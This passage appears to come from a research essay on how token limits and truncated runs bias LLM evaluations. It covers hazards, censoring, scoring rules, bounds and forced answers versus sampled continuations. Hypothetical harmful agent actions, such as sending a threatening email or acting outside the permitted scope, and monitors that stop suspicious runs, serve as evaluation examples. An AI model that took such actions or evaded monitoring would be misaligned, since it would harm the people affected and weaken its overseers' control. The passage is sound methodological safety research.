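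|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 39.2% | 0.8% | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| 8,000 | 66.5% | 3.5% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 32,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0% | 9.5% |

The completed-only rate rises from 2.0% to 9.5%, although the model and the prompts stay the same. Two evaluators who used different budgets could publish very different rates for the same model without either making an arithmetic error.

The *hazard* of an outcome is the rate at which it occurs among runs that are still unfinished. In the first interval, 8 of 1,000 runs end harmfully, a hazard of 0.008. In the second, 27 of the remaining 600 do (0.045), and in the third, 60 of the remaining 300 do (0.20). To get F₂, the evaluator multiplies each hazard by the share of runs still unfinished at the start of the interval and adds the results:

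F₂(32,000) = 1 × 0.008 + 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.095.

It would be a mistake to treat the harmless endings as censored too and estimate the time to harm alone. This would give 1 − 0.992 × 0.955 × 0.80, or about 24%, because it assumes runs that had already ended harmlessly could still have turned harmful.

If every run has the same budget, F₁, F₂ and S are the observed proportions, and the evaluator doesn't need hazards. Hazards become useful when budgets differ. If half of the runs had a limit of 4,000 tokens and half had 8,000, the evaluator could estimate the hazards for the first 4,000 tokens from all the runs and those for the next 4,000 from the runs with the higher limit. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which Bouke recommends for agent logs, does this at every step.

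No such method can fill in what happens beyond the largest budget. If every run were limited to 8,000 tokens, the last row of the table would be unknown, however carefully the evaluator modelled the first two.

In Jiang and colleagues' data, the scoring rule changes which of two models ranks higher. They sampled ten responses from each of ten models to each of 2,787 competition mathematics problems and set aside about half of the problems for evaluation. On those, 97.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's completed responses were correct, compared with 97.6% of Gemma 4 31B's. But Qwen hit the limit on 9.7% of its responses and Gemma on only 0.3%, so 88.2% of all Qwen's responses were correct within the limit, compared with 97.3% of Gemma's. Qwen would have matched Gemma's 97.3% only if about 93% of its truncated responses had ended correctly. The models ran with thinking mode off, so these counts don't show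 how often long reasoning traces would cause the same problem.

Survival analysis has also been used to study harm directly. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures time as the number of responses sampled from a prompt before an unsafe one appears. Prompts that produce no unsafe response before sampling stops are censored, like traces that reach their token limit.

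### When the stop itself is evidence

These calculations depend on why the runs stopped. Censoring is *administrative* if a rule fixed in advance ended the run, regardless of how the run was going. Raghu and colleagues state this as two conditions:

1. For a given task, the point where the limit falls is independent of the point where the outcome would have been settled.
2. For a given prefix, the fact that the run stopped there provides no further information about the outcome.

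A fixed limit of 8,000 tokens meets both conditions, but the limit can vary between runs. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) gives software agents different limits on different tasks, set so that each limit is independent of how long the agent would have taken, given the information used to choose that limit.

Truncated runs can differ from finished ones even under administrative censoring. If long runs tend to be more harmful, a fixed limit will cut off the more harmful runs and still meet both conditions. The conditions only guarantee that a run stopped at 8,000 tokens is like a run that reached 8,000 tokens and was allowed to continue. Sampled continuations can therefore replace the missing outcomes, but the completed-only rate can't.

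A monitor that stops suspicious runs breaks the first condition. Suppose a monitor stopped 100 of the 300 unfinished runs in the example because they looked dangerous, and the other 200 reached the token limit. If the average continuation probability is 0.50 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, the average over all 300 is still 0.20. But an evaluator who sampled continuations only from the second group and applied the result to all 300 would estimate a harm rate of 5.0% instead of 9.5%.

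The evaluator can still continue the runs that the monitor stopped, with the monitor switched off. If the monitor used only the prefix, this gives a valid estimate of what the model would have done without the monitor. If the monitor also used other information, such as a warning from a different run, the estimate may not be valid. To assess the model and monitor together, the evaluator should instead count the monitor's stop as an outcome. Bouke gives these stops their own category, alongside approved completion, safe stopping and action outside the permitted scope.

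Parser errors, which occur when the software can't interpret the model's output, are also informative. Raghu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B on 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It finished 163 tasks, reached the 30-step limit on 145 and produced parser errors on 192. The researchers counted only the 145 as administratively censored. They excluded the 192 from this analysis because malformed output is probably more common when the model is doing poorly on the task.

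Excluding those runs protected the statistical method, but a safety evaluator who did the same would report on only 308 of 500 runs. The other 192 should stay in the record as a separate category. How often runs stop for each reason also depends on the benchmark. On Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, only one of 278 runs reached the step limit, while 76 ended because of tool errors or environment shutdowns.

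### Scoring predictions about truncated runs

Missing outcomes also make it harder to test a probe or text monitor, because results on finished runs may not carry over to truncated ones. Raghu and colleagues therefore extended scoring rules such as the Brier score to truncated runs. Let p be the predicted probability of the event. If the outcome is missing but the continuation probability q is known, the expected Brier score is

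q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p².

The score for an unfinished run is the average of the scores for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As with finished runs, the best prediction is p = q. The researchers' full score adds up the scores for predictions at every step of a run, with more weight on the early ones.

When q is unknown, they suggest setting it to 0. They call this approximation pessimistic, which is correct when the event is success, because it assumes that no unfinished run would have succeeded. If the event is harm, the same approximation assumes that every unfinished run would have ended harmlessly, which is the most optimistic assumption possible.

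In the example, a monitor that predicts p = 0.20 for every truncated run gets the right average. If each run's q is 0.20, this monitor's expected Brier score on these runs is 0.16, which is better than the 0.20 for a monitor that always predicts 0 (lower is better). The simple rule sets q to 0, which changes the scores to 0.04 and 0, so the monitor that never predicts harm appears perfect. Setting q to 1 would instead favor a monitor that always predicts harm.

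Raghu and colleagues prove that the simple rule does reward reporting the true probability of a narrower outcome, in which a run both finishes within the budget and has the event. At the start of a run in the example, this probability is 3.5%, while the probability of eventual harm is 9.5%. The six-point difference is the probability that a run will hit the limit but would have ended in harm if it had continued.

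To see how far q is from 0 in practice, the researchers took runs that had reached the seven-step limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They continued each run up to ten times and kept the 87 runs that had at least five usable continuations. The average q for success was 0.24. It was 0 in about two-thirds of the runs, so the simple rule was a good guess for most of them, but it was a bad guess for the 23% in which q was above 0.5.

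The choice of rule affected the score for the model's own stated confidence, which was first rescaled to match observed success rates. On a log score, where higher is better, the simple rule gave −0.469 and the rule with estimated values of q gave −0.574. The simple rule made the predictions look better because most of them were below 0.5 and it counted every truncated run as a failure.

### What bounds can settle

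An evaluator who knows nothing about the missing outcomes can still report the range of possible results. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) does this for missing responses in a test of image recognition. With k known cases, u missing outcomes and n planned runs, the rate must lie between

k / n and (k + u) / n.

In the example, the range is 3.5% to 33.5%. Its width always equals the share of missing outcomes, so collecting more runs with the same truncation rate won't narrow it. The range accounts only for missing outcomes and not for sampling error, so it isn't a confidence interval.

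The range is narrow when few runs hit the limit. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know when to act and when to ask for clarification. GPT-OSS-120B hit the limit on 92 of 4,320 tasks. Its accuracy was 83.54% with those tasks counted as wrong, 85.36% with them left out and 85.67% with them counted as right, so the researchers' choice of rule made little difference.

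A range as wide as 3.5% to 33.5% can still be useful, because it can answer a yes-or-no question. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the main hypothesis was that models would score below zero under a stated scoring rule. Every model did so whether the truncated replies were counted as wrong, as abstentions or as the original grader had scored them, so the conclusion didn't depend on the missing endings.

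When the range doesn't settle which model is worse, the evaluator can use it to work out what further evidence would. The first model in the example has 35 known harmful runs and the second has 60, so the first is worse if more than 25 of its 300 truncated runs would have ended in harm, an average q above 8.3%. To check this, the evaluator could sample one continuation from each of 100 truncated runs chosen at random. If 20 of them end in harm, the 95% interval for the average q is roughly 12% to 28%, well above 8.3%. That fairly small sample would be enough to show that the first model is worse, if the second model's rate really is 6.0%.

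A wide range can also justify running the evaluation again. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested whether models do better on the published wording of a question than on a rewritten version, a sign that they may have seen the question in training. With a limit of 320 tokens, OLMo-2-7B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on the published wording. But 25.3% of its responses had hit the limit. Depending on those missing outcomes, the difference could have been anywhere from −24.5 to +25.8 points, and the paper calls bounds like these "too wide to settle anything."

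They announced a rerun with a 768-token limit before carrying it out, and reported its result next to the original. Only 0.2% of OLMo's responses hit the new limit, and the estimated difference was 0.8 points, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. In an earlier rerun, Qwen2.5-7B's truncation rate fell from 29.8% to zero and its accuracy on the published wording rose from 71% to 93%. The larger budget may not explain the whole rise, because the rerun also accepted answers in a format that the original scoring script had not recognised.

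### Budgets in deployment

Another objection is that deployed models have token budgets too. If a product stops the model after 8,000 tokens and discards unfinished runs, the 300 truncated runs do no harm, and 3.5% is the right answer. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) makes a similar choice for a test on legal documents, keeping responses that ran out of budget in the denominator because the aim is to measure what a single attempt achieves under the stated settings.

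The objection is correct for that question. F₂(B) is the probability of harm within the budget, and by that measure the first model is safer than the second, at 3.5% compared with 6.0%. The three-state record supports both readings. It also shows that the first model fails to finish 30% of its tasks, which the harm rate alone would not show.

But the within-budget rate applies only if deployment matches the test. A user may continue an unfinished run, the product may restart the task, or the developer may later raise the limit. In the example, raising the limit to 32,000 tokens would increase the harm rate from 3.5% to 9.5% with no change to the model.

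Bouke's calculation shows how a tight budget can make a slower agent look safer. Suppose that on each attempt, one agent has a 1% chance of completing its task and a 1% chance of acting outside its permitted scope, while a second agent has a 10% chance of each. With no limit on attempts, half of each agent's runs would eventually end outside the scope. With a limit of ten attempts, the rates are 9.2% and 44.6%, so the first agent looks almost five times as safe only because it is slower.

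A model that has been told its budget may also behave differently under a new one, for example by taking more risks as the limit approaches. The original rate is valid for the original budget, but the evaluator can't assume the same hazards will apply under a different budget. In 90 of the 102 evaluations, Bouke couldn't determine whether the agent had been told its budget.

An evaluation meant to show how a model behaves in one product should therefore report the rate within that product's budget. If the purpose is to find out what the model tends to do, the evaluator needs to estimate how the unfinished runs would have ended.

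### A scoring procedure

An evaluator can combine these ideas in five steps.

1. **Fix the rule before seeing the results.** The plan should name the main rate, the budget, the treatment of each kind of stop and the truncation rate that will trigger a rerun. Otherwise, the evaluator in the example could choose any of four rates after learning which model each one favours. Opoku and Banahene decided in advance that a rerun was adequate only if at most 1% of responses hit the limit. One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, still had 2.0%, so they labelled its result partial.

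2. **Log why each run stopped.** Token limits, early end tokens, monitors, parser errors and crashes need separate codes, because a larger budget can help only the runs that reached the token limit. Even then, it may not help a model stuck in a loop. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, the one result that failed the truncation check came from a model that kept producing endless strings of accent marks. If a run has already done the harm when it stops, for example by sending a threatening email, the evaluator should record it as harmful, because nothing is missing.

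3. **Rerun with a larger budget.** The evaluator should repeat all the runs, or continue the truncated ones from where they stopped. Restarting only the truncated runs under the old limit, and keeping those that finish, would replace long runs with short ones and bring back the bias of the completed-only rate. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) avoids this problem by not retrying selected cases at all. It gives unfinished responses no credit and reports how much higher the score could be.

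4. **Report the three counts and the bounds.** For the first model, these are 35 harmful, 665 harmless and 300 unfinished runs, with a range of 3.5% to 33.5%. If two models both have unfinished runs, the evaluator also needs a range for the difference between them. The lowest value treats the first model's missing outcomes as harmless and the second's as harmful, and the highest value does the reverse.

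5. **Correct the estimate with sampled continuations.** The corrected rate is the number of known harmful runs plus the sum of the estimated values of q, divided by the number of planned runs. Five continuations from each of the 300 truncated runs would estimate their average q with a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points. Because these runs make up only 30% of the total, this adds at most 0.4 points of error to the overall rate.

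If continuing every truncated run would take too much compute, the evaluator can continue a random sample. Raghu and colleagues also suggest training a separate model on the sampled results to estimate q for the rest. This model must not be the probe or monitor under test, because the evaluator would then be grading that probe or monitor partly against its own predictions.

Some runs may stay unfinished even then. Suppose that 20% of the continuations end in harm, 70% end harmlessly and 10% reach the new limit. The harm rate then lies between 9.5% and 12.5%, ignoring sampling error. The range shrinks from 30 percentage points to three, and its lower end is above the second model's 6.0%.

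## Does stopping a model early change its answer?

Stopping a model early often changes its answer to mathematics and science questions. Evaluators can use forced answers in place of sampled continuations only if stopping leaves the answer unchanged. Forced answers would save a lot of compute, since each takes a few dozen tokens, while sampling five continuations from each of 300 truncated runs can take millions.

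### The gap between forced answers and continuations

Wang and Zhu cut each trace at nine points and counted the answer as recoverable once at least six of eight natural continuations were correct (seven of eight for Qwen models with thinking mode off). By this standard, 52–88% of the tokens in a trace came after the answer was recoverable, depending on the model and on whether the task was mathematics, science or programming. Forced answers from the same early prefixes were much less accurate. The table shows how many percentage points they fell behind the continuations:

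| Model | 10% of trace | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 44 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 40 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 55 | 38 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode off | 41 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |

The first column is approximate. Other figures in the paper for Qwen3-32B after 10% of the trace imply gaps as small as 36 points, apparently because some count recoverable problems and others count correct continuations. The gap shrinks quickly on any of these measures, but an evaluator can't tell whether an unfinished trace is 10% or 70% complete.

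Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to the forcing phrase, which the model would rarely write so early. They express this as a bound:

gap ≤ d(P_free, P_forced),

where d is the total variation distance between what the model writes freely and what it writes after the phrase. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and "the answer is correct" is one such event. The bound therefore holds whatever causes the gap. Better evidence comes from their test of five forcing phrases on 100 problems. From the same prefixes, Qwen3-32B's forced answers were correct between 5% and 41% of the time, depending on the phrase. An evaluator who reports a forced answer should therefore also report the wording that produced it.

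On 208 of the 500 problems, Qwen3-32B's continuations recovered the answer after a tenth of the trace, but its forced answer was wrong. In 59% of these cases, the forced answer was only one or two characters long. In another 30%, it was an intermediate result. One problem applied the function 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and asked for the square root of the result. The answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after the second step.

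The continuations also had far more tokens to work with. Those that started a tenth of the way through averaged 2,276 tokens, about as many as remained in the original traces (2,163). On problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, continuations from that early prefix were 89.0% accurate, and the majority answer from eight fresh attempts was 87.6% accurate, so the prefix added very little. The continuations' success therefore doesn't show that the model already knew the answer at the cut. The prefix mattered more on graduate-level science questions, where fresh attempts scored 14–20 points lower than Wang and Zhu's method of continuing from prefixes. In both cases, forcing an answer removed work that the model would otherwise have done.

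Wang and Zhu found that Qwen3-32B's continuations were correct 81% of the time from the middle of the trace but only 68% from the 90% mark. They suggest that later reasoning can lead the model away from an answer it has already reached. But they also appear to have capped continuations at twice the remaining length of the original trace, which leaves very little room near the end, so some of the apparent failures may be continuations that were cut off.

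The form of the forced answer also affects accuracy. In *VERS* (2026), a model reasoned about each of 387 questions until its forced answer had stayed the same four times in a row. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points lower than letting the model go on reasoning. Closing the reasoning at the same point and letting the model write a response gave 49.4%, only 3.9 points lower. Writing a response probably lets the model finish some of its work after the reasoning has closed. In a safety evaluation, a full response is therefore likely to be a better substitute for a continuation than a one-word verdict.

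### Reading an answer from a stopped trace

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, compared several ways of reading a model's answer. They could take the model's own answer from a finished run. For an unfinished run, they closed the reasoning and picked the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. As a check, they also let the model write up to 16 tokens after the closure. They did this under both the prompt that had produced the trace and a neutral prompt, which separates the effect of the reasoning from that of instructions still visible when the model answers.

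They first tested the letter method on finished traces, where the model's own answer was known. The method's answer matched the model's in 98.3–100% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Closing the reasoning therefore rarely changes the answer once the model has finished. Wang and Zhu's explanation would lead us to expect this, since a model that has finished reasoning would write its answer next anyway. The test can't show that forced answers are accurate earlier in the trace.

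Evaluators should repeat this check for each model. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B's forced answers became less accurate between 90% and 100% of the trace. In 27% of its traces, the model had written a formatting command for boxed answers, which biased its next choice toward option A.

Carlon and colleagues then stopped runs at fixed token counts without warning. Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. Its accuracy rose to 60.0% when it was stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, close to the 76.8% it reached when it wasn't stopped.

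This rise makes forced answers look better than they were, because runs that had already finished kept their own answers. Both totals include the same finished runs, so subtracting them shows how the unfinished runs would have ended. The last column below comes from that subtraction:

| Model and stopping point | Runs still unfinished | Forced answer correct | Same runs' own later answer correct |
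|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 512 tokens | 403 of 500 | 52% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B, 2,048 tokens | 155 of 500 | 50% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 512 tokens | 200 of 500 | 36% | about 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 512 tokens | 136 of 500 | 40% | 67% |

The forced answers were correct about 20 to 27 percentage points less often than the later answers from the same runs. An evaluator who used forced answers for the missing outcomes would have badly underestimated these models' accuracy.

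The forced answers still reflected the reasoning they came from. When Carlon and colleagues replaced the start of Qwen3-14B's trace with an equally long passage from its reasoning about another question, accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. Accuracy was 43% when they shuffled the original passage's tokens and 39% when they used random tokens. The pattern was similar for gpt-oss-20b. Coherent reasoning about the wrong question lowered accuracy more than shuffled or random tokens did, which suggests that a forced answer depends heavily on what the latest text appears to support.

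Ballon and colleagues studied this in more detail with three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models. They cut each trace into tenths, made the model choose an answer after each tenth, and recorded the probability of every option. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, with the steepest gains in the last 40%. But on 7–11% of these questions, the model was right with no reasoning and wrong after the full trace.

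They also compared forced and natural outcomes from the same text by giving a second, usually stronger, model partial traces that had led the first model to a wrong answer. On the science questions, with 20% of the trace, the second model was right in 21–34% of cases when it had to answer at once and in 43–68% when it could go on reasoning. With 80% of the trace, it was right in 16–25% and 26–50% of cases, respectively. It also repeated the first model's mistake more often when forced to answer at once.

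The second model hadn't written the text it was continuing, so these results may exaggerate how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. Carlon and colleagues ran a similar test in which Qwen3-14B continued its own traces, using ones that had ended in wrong answers. The model was correct in 20–30% of cases when it answered immediately, and in 27–38% after a long continuation. The gain was smaller, but they had selected runs in which the model failed to recover the first time.

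### Whether partial reasoning is worse than none

If partial reasoning misled models, an evaluator might do better to discard the prefix and ask the question again with reasoning switched off. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report results in *Broken Chains* that seem to support this. They measured how many tokens four commercial models normally used on mathematics problems, then limited the models to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

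DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when it reasoned under the 50% limit and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. Under the 30% limit, the scores were 7% and 47%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with truncated reasoning under the tightest limit and 67% without reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored 0% with truncated reasoning under that limit and also did better without reasoning. Grok 4.1 was the exception, because it did better with truncated reasoning than with none, and it still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

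Su and colleagues describe imposing the limits and checking the output for the correct answer, but not ending the reasoning and asking the model for an answer. If they took no such step, many truncated runs scored zero because they contained no answer, and the comparison mostly shows which models could finish in time. This explanation is simpler than their suggestion that an incomplete trace leaves a model in an inconsistent state.

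Studies that close the reasoning generally find that partial reasoning helps. Qwen3-14B gained almost ten points on MMLU-Pro from its first 512 tokens. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) closed the reasoning at a set budget and left the model ample room to answer. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off, although more reasoning lowered accuracy for some combinations of model and task. An evaluator therefore has little reason to discard a prefix, even though a forced answer from it may be poor.

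### Hidden limits and announced limits

Carlon and colleagues' main tests stopped the model without warning, so the text before the stop was the same as it would have been with no limit. If the prompt mentions the limit, that text can change too. Continuations of it then estimate what the model would have done under that prompt, which may differ from what it would do if the prompt didn't mention a limit.

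Models are bad at following a stated token limit. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to reason for 256 tokens, it used 433. When asked for 1,024, it used 735. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a maximum number of tokens and told it to choose a suitable strategy. Its reasoning became 12–17% shorter, but raising the limit from 512 to 16,384 barely changed the typical length. On science questions, only 1.9% of runs with a 512-token limit stayed within it. A probe could identify the limit from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, but mostly failed once the reasoning had begun.

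A prompt's wording can matter more than the token limit it announces. Carlon and colleagues compared nine prompts on 500 questions, with eight runs each. One prompt gave no limit and told the model to be very concise and to "Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." It cut the median trace from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raised accuracy at a 512-token stop from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from runs that finished sooner. But the forced answer was also 2.7 points more accurate in pairs where neither run had finished, so the instruction had changed the content of the unfinished reasoning as well as its length. Announcing a limit that matched the actual stop had no clear benefit.

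*Mind the Cap* (2026) measured the effect of announcing a token limit by changing only the number in the prompt. The real limit stayed at 2,048 tokens, which was high enough not to interfere. In one of four tests, on questions in Thai, Qwen3-8B scored 63.2% when told it had 128 tokens and 58.1% when told it had 2,048. The other three tests found no significant effect. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), enforcing a budget changed how many bugs coding agents fixed, but announcing it had no more effect than adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt.

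Training can make a model respond much more strongly to a stated token budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) told a model that it had a 4,000-token reasoning budget but let it write up to 64,000 tokens. Before the model was trained with this message, its average response shortened only from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens, and its accuracy didn't change. A version trained with the message, and cut off at the stated limit during training, shortened its responses from 5,600 to 2,500 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%, although it had ample room to continue.

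A warning partway through the reasoning may have a different effect from one in the prompt. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b shows "panic" when told to speed up. For a hard stop on mathematics problems, cutting Qwen3-8B's trace mid-sentence rather than at a paragraph break made little difference.

Limited evidence suggests that token budgets can affect harmful behaviour differently from accuracy. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instructed 12 models to stay within budgets of 10 to 4,000 tokens. As the budget grew, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on ordinary questions rose from 10.4% to 79.4%, but its security score, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions and several other risks, peaked at 120 tokens.

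Zhang and colleagues scored a missing final answer as zero on both kinds of question, so truncation alone can't easily explain why security was lower at larger budgets. But the model was both told its budget and held to it, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the announcement and of having more room to write. The evaluator in the email case should record whether the prompt mentioned a limit and keep the same wording when restoring the run.

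### Models trained to answer from unfinished reasoning

Developers can also train models to give better forced answers. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) start with two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and writes a full trace r and an answer y to each question x. The other, the student, receives only a randomly chosen fraction of the trace, r̄, and learns to reproduce the teacher's answer probabilities. Training minimises

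KL(p_teacher(y | x, r) ‖ p_student(y | x, r̄)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The student never learns from the correct answers themselves.

This training can greatly improve forced answers. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26% to 64% with 128 reasoning tokens, and from 55% to 86% with 256. The training sometimes reduced accuracy at large token budgets, including a drop from 34% to 24% on one set of hard mathematics problems. The trained models also wrote shorter traces, although the training didn't reward brevity.

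A forced answer from the student means something different from one given by the original model. Many full traces can follow the same prefix, and the student isn't given the one the teacher wrote, so its best prediction gives each answer its average probability across those traces. For a choice between refusing and complying, that average is the teacher's continuation probability q. A perfectly trained student would therefore predict what the original model would have done, using only as much compute as a forced answer.

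Silvestri and Cetin's student models fall well short of this ideal. Qwen3-4B solves about 94% of GSM8K problems with its full reasoning, so a perfect predictor would give the correct answer an average probability of about 94% at any prefix length. The student was right only 64% of the time after 128 tokens. The training also changes what the student writes when it reasons freely, so its forced answers may not match the answers it would reach if allowed to finish. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a developer used this kind of training can't assume that the gap measured on one model applies to another.

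### What carries over to refusal and harmful action

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with one correct answer. Carlon and colleagues note that their tasks had no safety constraint or competing objective. On such questions, stopping a model early usually makes it less accurate, so the direction of the error is predictable. A choice between refusing and complying has no correct answer that longer reasoning tends toward. In Ri and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning made some models more likely to refuse and others more likely to comply.

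The gap could also be smaller for refusals. A model forced to answer partway through a sum may have only an intermediate result to report, but it can refuse a request at any point. A smaller gap would fit the evidence that many refusals are settled early. The size of the gap is harder to predict for borderline requests, where the outcome may still be undecided when the model is stopped.

For now, an evaluator should label such a result "refused when forced to answer" and count it separately from runs that ended in refusal. A forced response that complies still shows that the model can produce the harmful output from that prefix. But it doesn't show how often the model would have done so if left to continue, and a forced refusal doesn't show that the run was safe.

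### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could compare forced and natural outcomes directly from the same prefixes. Ri and colleagues have done something close to the forced half for refusal, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled continuations after each sentence, which supplies the natural half. The two halves need the same models, prompts and cuts:

1. Choose requests on which a model sometimes complies and sometimes refuses, together with scenarios in which it sometimes takes a single harmful action, such as sending a threatening email. Clear-cut requests would make the methods agree without testing them.
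2. Sample traces with a large budget and cut them at fixed token counts, not at percentages of their final length, without announcing a limit.
3. From each prefix, sample 50 natural continuations and 50 forced responses. Repeat the forced responses with several closing phrases, including a bare end-of-reasoning marker.
4. Score every outcome with the same judge. In the action scenarios, let the model use simulated tools after the closure, and record "no action" separately from refusal.
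5. Run the same comparison at the natural end of finished traces, where forced and natural outcomes should agree.

For each prefix, let f be the share of forced responses that are harmful and q the share of natural continuations that are harmful. The average of f − q would show whether forcing overstates or understates the overall rate of harm, but it could hide large errors in judging individual runs. If f were 40 points too high on half of the prefixes and 40 points too low on the other half, the average would be zero even though most individual estimates were badly wrong. Researchers should also report the average of (f − q)². Chance alone makes this larger than zero, so they should subtract the part expected from sampling, which is about f(1 − f)/50 + q(1 − q)/50 for each prefix with 50 samples of each kind.

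Two hundred prefixes from different prompts would probably be enough to detect a bias that matters. If the true differences had a standard deviation of 30 points across prefixes, the average of f − q would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. At 5,000 tokens each, the natural continuations would take 50 million tokens for each model and cutting point.

If both measures were close to zero on borderline prompts, evaluators could use forced responses and save most of that compute. If the bias were consistent, they could still correct an overall rate, as long as they measured the bias on the same model. If the differences varied widely between prefixes, they would have to sample continuations to judge any particular run.

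## Do responses that hit the limit differ from those that finish?

Responses that hit the token limit usually differ from those that finish, so dropping them biases the result. On mathematics and science questions, the responses that finish early are mostly answers to easy questions, so dropping the unfinished ones makes a model look more accurate than it is. On harmful requests, refusing takes less text than giving instructions, so dropping unfinished responses can make a model look safer than it is.

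### Accuracy among finished and truncated responses

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with reasoning switched on and a limit of 512 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. Only 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the truncated responses, 31.8% were correct. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two:

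0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

To score a truncated response, a script looked for a boxed answer, then for a phrase announcing an answer, and if it found neither, took the last number in the text. In an unfinished calculation, the last number is often an intermediate result, so the 31.8% is not the share of truncated responses that would have ended correctly.

Results at a higher limit show roughly how these responses would have ended. Nie and colleagues' software always picked the most likely token, so raising the limit should extend each response without changing its beginning. At 2,048 tokens, the model was about as accurate with reasoning as without it, where accuracy had levelled off at about 93%. If the responses that finished within 512 tokens kept their answers, about 90% of the truncated responses must have ended correctly. The accuracy gap between the two groups is then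 about nine percentage points, not 67. Dropping the truncated responses would overstate accuracy by about six points, while scoring their unfinished text understated it by 36.

The gap can be larger on harder questions. Carlon and colleagues' totals for Qwen3-14B on 500 multiple-choice questions imply the following:

| When the run finished | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Within 512 tokens | 97 | about 93% |
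| Between 512 and 2,048 tokens | 248 | about 75% |
| After 2,048 tokens | 155 | about 70% |

The model's accuracy over all 500 runs was 76.8%. Among only the runs that finished within the limit, accuracy would have been 93% at a limit of 512 tokens, 16 points too high, and 80% at a limit of 2,048, three points too high.

An evaluator with a limit of 2,048 tokens could have noticed this problem from the finished runs alone, because the longer ones were less accurate. The same check works for harm. If longer finished responses are more often harmful, the truncated ones probably differ from the average finished response. The check needs no new runs, but it can't show how large the bias is because it doesn't measure responses beyond the limit.

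A completed-only rate can also be based on very few responses. Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model that writes longer traces, finished only 0.7% of its GSM8K responses within 512 tokens, or about nine out of 1,319.

### What a higher limit recovers

Models differ a lot in how their truncated responses would have ended. Opoku and Banahene tested five models on the same 200 GSM8K questions, first with a limit of 320 tokens and later with 768. The scores below are for the published wording of the questions. The truncation rates also include the rewritten versions.

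| Model | Truncated at 320 tokens | Score at 320 tokens | Score at 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 0.475 | 0.695 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 0.710 | 0.930 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3% | 0.720 | 0.865 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5% | 0.475 | 0.485 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.3% | 0.820 | 0.875 |

With the higher limit, nearly every response finished. SmolLM2's score rose by only one point, which suggests that most of its long responses would have ended in wrong answers. Counting unfinished responses as wrong was therefore nearly right for that model, but it may have lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by as much as 22 points.

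The reruns also used a new scoring script, which may account for some of the increase. The original script looked for an answer phrase that the smaller Qwen model wrote in 2.7% of its responses and the larger one in 8.8%. An evaluator who has to change both the limit and the script can separate their effects by rescoring the saved responses with the new script before rerunning the models with the new limit.

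Dropping truncated responses does less damage when comparing two conditions that lose similar responses. In Opoku and Banahene's comparison of published and rewritten questions, OLMo hit the 320-token limit on 24.5% of the published questions and 25.8% of the rewritten ones. Keeping only the questions with no truncated response left 120 of the 200, and the estimated advantage of the published wording changed from 1.5 points to −0.8 points. Both estimates are within the rerun's margin of error. An evaluator comparing two models can't assume that they lose similar responses, because one may hit the limit far more often.

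### Responses that remain unfinished at high limits

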